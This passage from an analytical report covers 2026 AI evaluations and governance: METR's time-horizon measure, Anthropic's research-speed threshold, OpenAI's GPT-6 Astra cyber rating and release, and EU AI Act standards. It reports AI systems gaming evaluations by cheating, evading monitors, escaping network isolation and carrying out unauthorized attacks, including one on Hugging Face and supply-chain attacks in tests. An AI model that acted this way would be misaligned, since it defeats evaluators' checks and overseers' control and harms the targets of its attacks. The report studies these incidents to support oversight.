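where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model passes 80% of its attempts at one-hour tasks and 20% at 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 at one hour and 1 to 4 at 16 hours. The formula assumes that each doubling of task length divides the odds by the same factor, which is two here. The odds therefore reach 1 to 1 after two doublings, so the model's horizon is four hours, even though it never attempted a four-hour task.

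A model with a four-hour horizon usually finishes tasks much faster than a person would, so the figure does not mean that it can work alone for four hours. It also does not mean that the model can do half a day of an employee's work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and that the people METR timed were new to them, unlike an employee who knows the project.

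The time a task takes humans is also only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

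### Why long horizons are unstable

METR's 2026 test suite had 228 tasks, but only five took 16 hours or longer and none took more than 30. When METR introduced this version in January, 31 tasks took eight hours or more, and it had measured human times for only five of those (METR, 2026). Once a model passes most of the long tasks, the task length at which it succeeds half the time lies beyond the data, and METR has to extrapolate.

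Suppose a model passes 18 of 20 attempts at one-hour tasks and 15 of 20 at eight-hour tasks, and the suite has no tasks longer than eight hours. Its odds of success fall from 9 to 3 as task length increases eightfold. If that trend continues, the odds reach 1, or a 50% success rate, at 64 hours, which is the model's time horizon. One more success at eight hours would raise the horizon to about 280 hours. METR's real suite has many more data points, but its results for the strongest models depend on similar extrapolation. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

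METR had already found an error that most affected its estimates for strong models. Its fitting procedure used regularization, a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A shallower curve takes longer to fall to 50%, so METR overestimated strong models' horizons. Removing the penalty on 3 March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

The March post on modeling assumptions also tested other reasonable choices. Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, had a corrected horizon of about 12 hours. Excluding the tasks METR had made public reduced it to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a few of them. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell to nine hours, because the better results on short tasks made the curve steeper. The time horizon is a poor basis for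 a fixed threshold because it can fall when performance improves.

The human times are uncertain too. METR found that 80% of its expert estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Time horizons are therefore better suited to tracking the pace of progress than to deciding whether a model has passed an absolute limit. ErnestScribbler adds that the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people.

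### Three results for one model

In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 26 June 2026, METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same agent software.

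| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The lowest figure is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out. The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

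None of the three ways to score cheating is clearly right. Counting it as failure probably understates the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for tasks it did not solve honestly. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR also thinks that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so another evaluator could get a different result from the same model. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

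### What METR's judgment rested on

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, the higher of two levels in OpenAI's policy. It based these conclusions on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, from which it inferred that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones.

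The time horizon therefore contributed little to the risk assessment. It had mattered more in an earlier METR evaluation, of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR estimated that model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, and used the estimate to support a finding of low risk. Even the top of that interval was under six hours, whereas METR could not set a comparable upper limit from the results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

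METR was probably still right. Even a 270-hour horizon would describe tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas research also requires people to choose questions and judge whether a result means anything. METR's conclusion can therefore hold under all three treatments of cheating. It also depends on the best existing models being unable to automate AI research. Later evidence supports this premise, since Anthropic told METR in the autumn that AI was speeding up its research mainly by assisting people.

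The evidence is weaker than the conclusion it supports. A trend can suggest what the next model will be like, but it cannot reveal a model that departs from the trend, which is the case an evaluator most needs to catch. The benchmark scores could have revealed such a model, but they came from OpenAI, whose model was being evaluated. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff also had to approve METR's post. METR reports that their review changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

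OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after METR's post. There appears to be no public evidence that the evaluation changed the release date or conditions. On its release page, OpenAI describes human and automated testing of the models and their safeguards before general availability, with an emphasis on misuse. METR's conclusion gave OpenAI no reason to wait, so the on-schedule release does not show how the company would have responded to a worse result.

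Public release is also late to check for this risk, because a company can use a model for its own research long before then. In November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the level below Critical. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI describing it as the first model at that level that the company was deploying externally. This wording does not rule out earlier models at that level that OpenAI used only internally.

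### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic's test for the same risk is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the speed of research. This is closer to the actual concern than a time horizon, because it measures AI's effect on research instead of its performance on substitute tasks. But it requires estimating how fast the company would have advanced without AI, which can't be observed.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticized for its small sample, framing and coarse questions.

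In August Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version that METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

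The public statement was too confident for an estimate that close and uncertain. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 was over its biological threshold, so it applied the stronger protections. The same precaution here would have meant acting as if the doubling had happened.

METR also made its own estimate. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October, saw internal data and held about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

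The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Its scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analysis choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including all developers' models gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

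The threshold counts only the acceleration that AI caused, which METR guessed was about 80% of the total. If research is 100% faster and AI accounts for 80 of those percentage points, AI alone has made it 1.8 times as fast, which is short of the doubling that the threshold requires. Research would have to be 2.25 times as fast overall for AI alone to have doubled its speed. But METR's range for the overall speed goes up to 3 times, in which case AI alone would have made research 2.6 times as fast. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the opinion of METR's Ajeya Cotra that Anthropic already appeared to be past its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

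### An index that Claude rates

Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. In September 2026, the company reported that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings.

This creates an obvious conflict, though not necessarily a deliberate one. A model may misjudge how much another model contributed to a piece of work, and two Claude models may miss the same things. Caban warns that evaluations which use one provider's models at several stages can look more valid than they are, because the errors are not independent. People who did not work on the projects could rate a random sample and compare their ratings with Claude's. A poor match would show that the index needed correcting, though a close match would not prove it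 right.

Even an accurate index would not measure the speed of research. Suppose the 26% refers to working time, Claude does this work instantly, and everything else takes as long as before. Projects then take 74% of the original time, so research is about 1.35 times as fast. AI assistance with the other 74% could make research well over twice as fast without changing the index.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. The estimates could also overstate how much AI speeds up whole projects. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments, even infinitely productive staff can only double its speed.

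### Who could approve such a measure

No public authority has formally accepted any of these measures for deciding whether a model may be released. In nuclear regulation, a method would at least have to pass review by people who had not worked on it. METR designed the time horizon, runs the tests and interprets the results. Anthropic wrote its own threshold, supplies the data and decides whether it has crossed that threshold.

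METR came close to that role at Anthropic. It took no payment apart from free use of the company's models, and it drew its own conclusions. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details could show competitors how to go faster. That is a good reason to withhold the details from the public but a much weaker one to withhold them from a regulator, since nuclear and pesticide regulators regularly examine trade secrets without publishing them.

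An authority would also have to pay for new tests. Esposito and Zhang argue that private test makers will invest too little, because most of the benefit goes to others and hard questions become more expensive to write as models improve. They recommend secret questions, public procedures and independent governance. This would suit time horizons. Keeping the tasks secret would make it harder for developers to train for them, and publishing the rule on cheating would let everyone see how much that rule affects the result.

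Approval would mean little without something to check the measure against, such as AI's record at real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show models completing much shorter tasks than extrapolations from METR's chart predict, and that the gap is growing. These data come from companies too, and they depend on which tasks employees choose to give the models, but they still offer a check on whether success in the suite carries over to office work.

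METR has begun to test more of what research involves. On 20 November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's employees found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This result supports the June conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol better than any of the three horizons did, although METR's own staff were again the judges.

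The most direct way to check whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold would be an experiment like the laboratory trial with novices. A company could randomly assign comparable research projects to teams with and without its latest model and have outsiders assess the results. The experiment would slow some of the company's research, and a short trial would miss gains that build up over a year, but it would provide the missing comparison with research done without AI. Anthropic has instead promised its own report on where it stands against its policy, so the company will again be the first to judge whether it has crossed the threshold.

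## Cyber evaluations and the release of GPT-6 Astra, 2026

METR and Anthropic were unsure whether AI had crossed a threshold for speeding up research, but OpenAI reached a firmer answer about cyber skills. On 1 September 2026 it concluded that GPT-6 Astra had crossed the highest cyber threshold in its policy, and two days later it began releasing the model with safeguards and limits on access. The main remaining doubt was whether the safeguards would hold against malicious users and against the model acting on its own.

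### The levels in OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability and sets two levels for each. It addresses severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human help |
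| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction |
| AI self-improvement | Equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

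A High model needs security controls during development and adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified the Critical safeguards. The framework therefore required it to "halt further development" until it had done so, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach and addressed its legal duties in a separate document.

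OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests a model may have crossed a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs the results with other evidence and can ask for deeper study. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and Barnett and Thiergart view capability evaluations the same way.

The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members, makes the final decision and may act without the group. The board can reverse the decision. Outsiders test a model's capabilities only if OpenAI decides that the model needs deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". The process has no equivalent of the NRC's rule that peer reviewers must be independent of the work under review.

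### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an internal cyber evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI was already tightening its controls when the first results for Astra came in.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber level. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached this view the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. Its benchmarking was still under way, and government agencies and AI safety organizations had not yet done the testing that OpenAI planned with them.

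OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and continued the rest. This was precautionary classification, but with a partial pause instead of a halt. The framework allows that because it calls for additional safeguards when OpenAI expects a model to reach the Critical level. Acting within a day of a preliminary result was also sensible, because a false alarm would have delayed the company's research by some weeks, whereas the Hugging Face attack had just shown what could happen during testing.

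By 18 August OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the largest planned training run and a significant number of other workloads were still on hold. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the workloads it monitored. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August.

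OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) presents the evidence for the Critical rating. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of its ability to exploit known software flaws. OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra then found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The public test alone would have been a weak basis for the rating, but the later work addressed its main fault and more closely matched the wording of the threshold.

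Irregular, an outside evaluator, was less sure about hardened targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. The two findings can both be true, since "hardened" has no exact meaning and a failure under one set of conditions does not disprove a success under another. OpenAI was right to give more weight to the successes.

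The safeguards had a weaker basis. On 18 August OpenAI still described the revision of its framework as future work, and it does not seem to have published a revised version before it named Astra Critical. Instead, OpenAI used its 1 September announcement both to set out what safeguards for such a model had to achieve and to conclude that Astra's were sufficient for release.

### What was known at release

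OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. Other users got a model trained to refuse harmful cyber requests, with classifiers and monitors that could stop a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that these safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

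OpenAI's main published figure on misuse was that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to get around its refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time. This is not an estimate of the actual risk, because real attempts are not independent and a user also has to get past the classifiers and account monitoring. But it shows that a per-request refusal rate is a poor measure of protection against a persistent attacker.

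The comparison with the older model may also overstate Astra's improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the prompts for one group of such tests came from systems instructed to defeat earlier models, so those models naturally do badly on them. OpenAI took half of those prompts from a system it had not used in training Astra, which provides a useful check on whether the improvement carries over to new attacks.

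OpenAI built simulations based on the Hugging Face incident to test how the model behaved without a malicious user. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far, meaning the one that best kept to its instructions and limits. On 9 September, six days after release began, it expanded the system card's account of how these tests related to Astra's training and added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The original card should have included this warning, because the company was already relying on the result.

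OpenAI did disclose one serious limitation on the day of release. Its *Safety overview* (2026) said that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instructed it to.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a version of Astra before release and published its results on 28 September. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that in simulations with the cyber classifiers switched off, the model carried out unauthorized attack activity more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

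AISI thus ranked Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in the opposite order from OpenAI. Ability may explain part of the difference, since a stronger model completes more of what it attempts. The tests also differed, and a model can learn to behave well in familiar situations without doing so elsewhere. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI considered the main limitation of its results to be that the model might have known it was in a simulation. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's simulated tests, in which Astra did well.

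It is unclear how much of this OpenAI knew on 3 September. Independent findings that the model had gone beyond its permitted scope were already public when Gooding wrote about the release in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, so the company may well have known of the problem. AISI's result did not by itself require OpenAI to withhold the model, because the classifiers that AISI had switched off exist to block such activity. But OpenAI describes alignment as its primary defense and monitoring as an additional layer, and the result gave reason to doubt the model's alignment.

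### Release with restrictions

Restricted release has advantages over waiting. Defenders can use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window" that may soon close. While OpenAI runs the model on its own computers, it can easily extend access to one group or withdraw it from another. Use by a small group also produces evidence about the safeguards that laboratory tests may miss. Keeping Astra from the public would not have removed the danger exposed at Hugging Face, because that danger arose inside OpenAI.

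The case is weaker than it was for the biological ratings, however. Safeguards were then a cheap precaution against a danger that might not have existed. For Astra, OpenAI accepted that the danger was real. Keep the biological example's losses of 100 for unprotected release and 1 for safeguards, and suppose that withholding Astra would cost its users 10 in lost benefits. If the restrictions prevent a share e of the harm, the loss from restricted release is

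1 + 100 × (1 − e),

which is below 10 only if e exceeds 0.91. Safeguards that prevent 80% of the harm, as that example assumed, would give a loss of 21. The refusal rate of 91.5% may seem to clear the bar, but it measures the share of test requests refused, not the share of harm prevented. Nobody has published an estimate of e for Astra.

The figures are invented, and a lower estimate of the harm would make restricted release look much better. If unrestricted release would cause a loss of 20, restrictions would need to prevent only 55% of it. People who read the test results the same way may therefore still disagree about the release because they estimate the harm differently.

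Reversibility also offers limited protection. OpenAI can close an attacker's account within minutes of discovering misuse, but that does not restore stolen data or repair a damaged system. It must first discover the misuse, and its own tests had raised doubts about monitoring. OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were good enough, and it would have lost revenue if it had found that they were not.

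Later tests made the Critical rating more convincing. On 1 December AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an evaluation on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that AISI had spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The results suggest that OpenAI's rating was closer to the truth than Irregular's more cautious finding, although AISI tested one simulated network, not "many hardened real-world critical systems".

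These results came almost three months after the release of GPT-6 Astra and about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's. AISI had again disabled the safeguards, and it regarded the results as a minimum. In TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the model on sale had stricter protections. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks every customer can do what AISI did. It also means that the tests measured the capabilities the safeguards have to restrict, without testing whether the safeguards can restrict them.

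Restricting a model makes sense when its capabilities are uncertain, but is a poor response to doubt about whether the restrictions work. Limiting Astra's strongest functions to a few testers was well justified, but the wider release needed better evidence that the complete system would resist attack with every safeguard running. Although OpenAI had people inside and outside the company look for ways around its safeguards, its 1 September announcement did not specify a failure rate that would have stopped the release.

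### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI then made the opposite decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September, the day of AISI's first report, that OpenAI had shelved the model's October release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, confirmed that the company had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

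No outside body had approved the tests, but this mattered much less here than in the release of GPT-6 Astra, because a failed safety test is stronger evidence than a pass. A mistake would also have had limited consequences. Customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the line of models was delayed by only a few weeks.

Requiring outside approval before a developer may act on a bad result would therefore be a mistake. The decision also shows that developers do not always give in to commercial pressure, although it came after OpenAI's agents had caused several public incidents, when another failure would have been especially damaging to the company.

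### Safety cases before training

Holding back a release does not address risks during training. On 20 September, a model in training got past OpenAI's network isolation and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

On 28 September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

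A safety case for a training run might, for example, claim that the model cannot reach the internet. The argument would be that several independent barriers block access, and the evidence would be the results of attempts to break through each one. Setting this out helps reviewers find the assumption on which the whole case depends, which here is that the barriers are independent. That assumption is false if the barriers share a fault.

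OpenAI's proposal moves the safety case from deployment to training. This makes it harder to write because there is no finished model to test, and training changes a model, sometimes in unexpected ways. The evidence has to come from smaller runs, earlier versions and the barriers around the model. OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring during training because it is less certain of the model's alignment at that stage, but the September incident showed that isolation can fail too. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

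By 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the conclusions, with oversight by a board committee. Without review by outside experts, a safety case can become a record of why the company was already confident. Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* proposes that developers defend their assumptions before such experts.

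At about the start of December, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold. The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The usual formula is

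perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower figure.

Perplexity is precise, but it is an unfinished method for setting limits. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own figures, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI wants the first threshold to focus on whether developers can still monitor a model, and a rule based on that would address the danger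 more directly.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could supply some of the missing scrutiny. On 12 September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. METR was already at Anthropic for its study of research speed. OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November.

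ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the work. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. These are sensible choices because they include the tests and safeguards OpenAI relies on when it decides to release a model.

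thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that the access is narrower than Altman promised. The evaluators receive "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the September White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Selective access could be enough to answer a well-defined question, but it makes evaluators less likely to find problems that nobody thought to ask about.

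Apollo's publication terms are better than those for METR's June report on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

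Timing is a greater weakness. Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months, so its assessment will probably end in March 2027 at the earliest, long after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. The announced terms cover access and publication, and do not appear to let any evaluator delay a training run or a release. A finding could still change OpenAI's behavior through public embarrassment, pressure from customers or lawsuits. California sued the company in the week the agreements became public, alleging dozens of loss-of-control incidents.

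OpenAI has itself asked governments to strengthen public bodies that test models before deployment. In September it also called for international standards that define high-quality evidence, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Such standards would let evaluators judge OpenAI by criteria other than its own. A public body with the power to refuse permission for deployment could also make OpenAI wait for the evaluators' reports.

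## The EU AI Act and evaluation standards not yet written

OpenAI set its own cyber threshold, tested GPT-6 Astra against it and decided its safeguards were good enough. The EU's AI Act makes evaluation a legal duty and gives public authorities the power to enforce it. But the EU adopted the Act in 2024, before anyone had written the methods companies would need in order to comply. By early December 2026, only one supporting standard had legal force, and it mainly concerns how a company organizes its work.

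### Two kinds of duty

The Act's "high-risk" rules cover AI systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in products listed in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. Among other things, providers of these systems must manage risks and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act does not specify that level numerically.

A provider can fill that gap with a harmonized standard, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support a particular law. Following one gives a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities treat the system as meeting the requirements the standard covers. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that complies in some other way has to show for itself that its system meets those requirements.

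Suppose a company sells software that wrongly rejects 4% of qualified job applicants. Without a standard, the company has to persuade the authorities that 4% is acceptable, and authorities in two countries may disagree. If a standard specified how to measure the error rate and allowed up to 5%, the company would only have to show that it had measured correctly.

A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires their providers to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" but does not name any.

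*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) argues that the Act requires evaluation without defining it technically. Providers therefore have to define it while the methods are still in dispute. The paper also gives a reason for this restraint, which is that detailed rules in such a fast-moving field would soon be out of date.

Article 55 calls for protocols that are both standardized and state of the art, but a protocol becomes standardized only after many people have agreed on it, and by then it may no longer be state of the art. The first harmonized AI standard took 41 months from the Commission's request to legal effect, while models passed the human level on SuperGLUE, the language benchmark that Esposito and Zhang discuss, in under 18 months. Article 55 also offers no guidance on disputes like the one over how to score GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

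### How a standard gains legal force

The European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the EU's ombudsman. The Commission first sends a request to the standards bodies, which for AI were CEN (general standards) and CENELEC (electrotechnical standards). Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. National standards bodies comment on each draft in a stage called the enquiry, and there is normally a formal vote before publication.

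A published standard has no legal effect until the Commission assesses it and cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The presumption of conformity begins with that citation. The NRC's endorsement of PRA standards plays a similar role. The European Parliament or a member state can still object after citation, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

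The Commission has limited influence over the content of the standards. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21's work as non-voting observers, and it says it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements. It relies on its own staff to assess AI standards against those requirements. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the existing drafts as a rehearsal for that assessment.

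The officials will check whether a standard provides the protection the law requires and whether it follows the Commission's request. The European Commission's *General FAQ* similarly describes a check that standards accurately reflect the legal provisions. An official could reject a test that measured the wrong thing because it would protect people poorly. But these criteria don't explicitly require validation, and a standard could match every clause of the Act before anyone had checked that its measurements work in practice.

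As a fallback, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if, for example, the standards bodies miss a deadline and no standard is expected to be cited within a reasonable time. These specifications give the same presumption of conformity. By the end of August 2025 the standards bodies had missed two deadlines, so the Commission probably had grounds to use this power for at least some requirements. But the Commission must repeal a common specification once it cites a standard on the same subject, so companies might have had to adapt twice.

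Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the writing of the standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, but the Commission had replied to an earlier request that it held no documents showing them. Without that information, the Commission is in a weak position to approve the standards. The NRC at least requires PRA peer reviewers to be independent of the work, and nobody can check that independence without knowing who employs the reviewers.

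The complaint does not prove that companies have distorted any standard. ANEC, a European consumer organization, took part in drafting the first standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Still, the ombudsman was concerned enough to ask the Commission on 27 November 2026 for more openness, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records.

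### One standard in three years

The Commission asked for the high-risk standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. After the standards bodies missed it, the Commission revised the request and extended the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) gives these dates.

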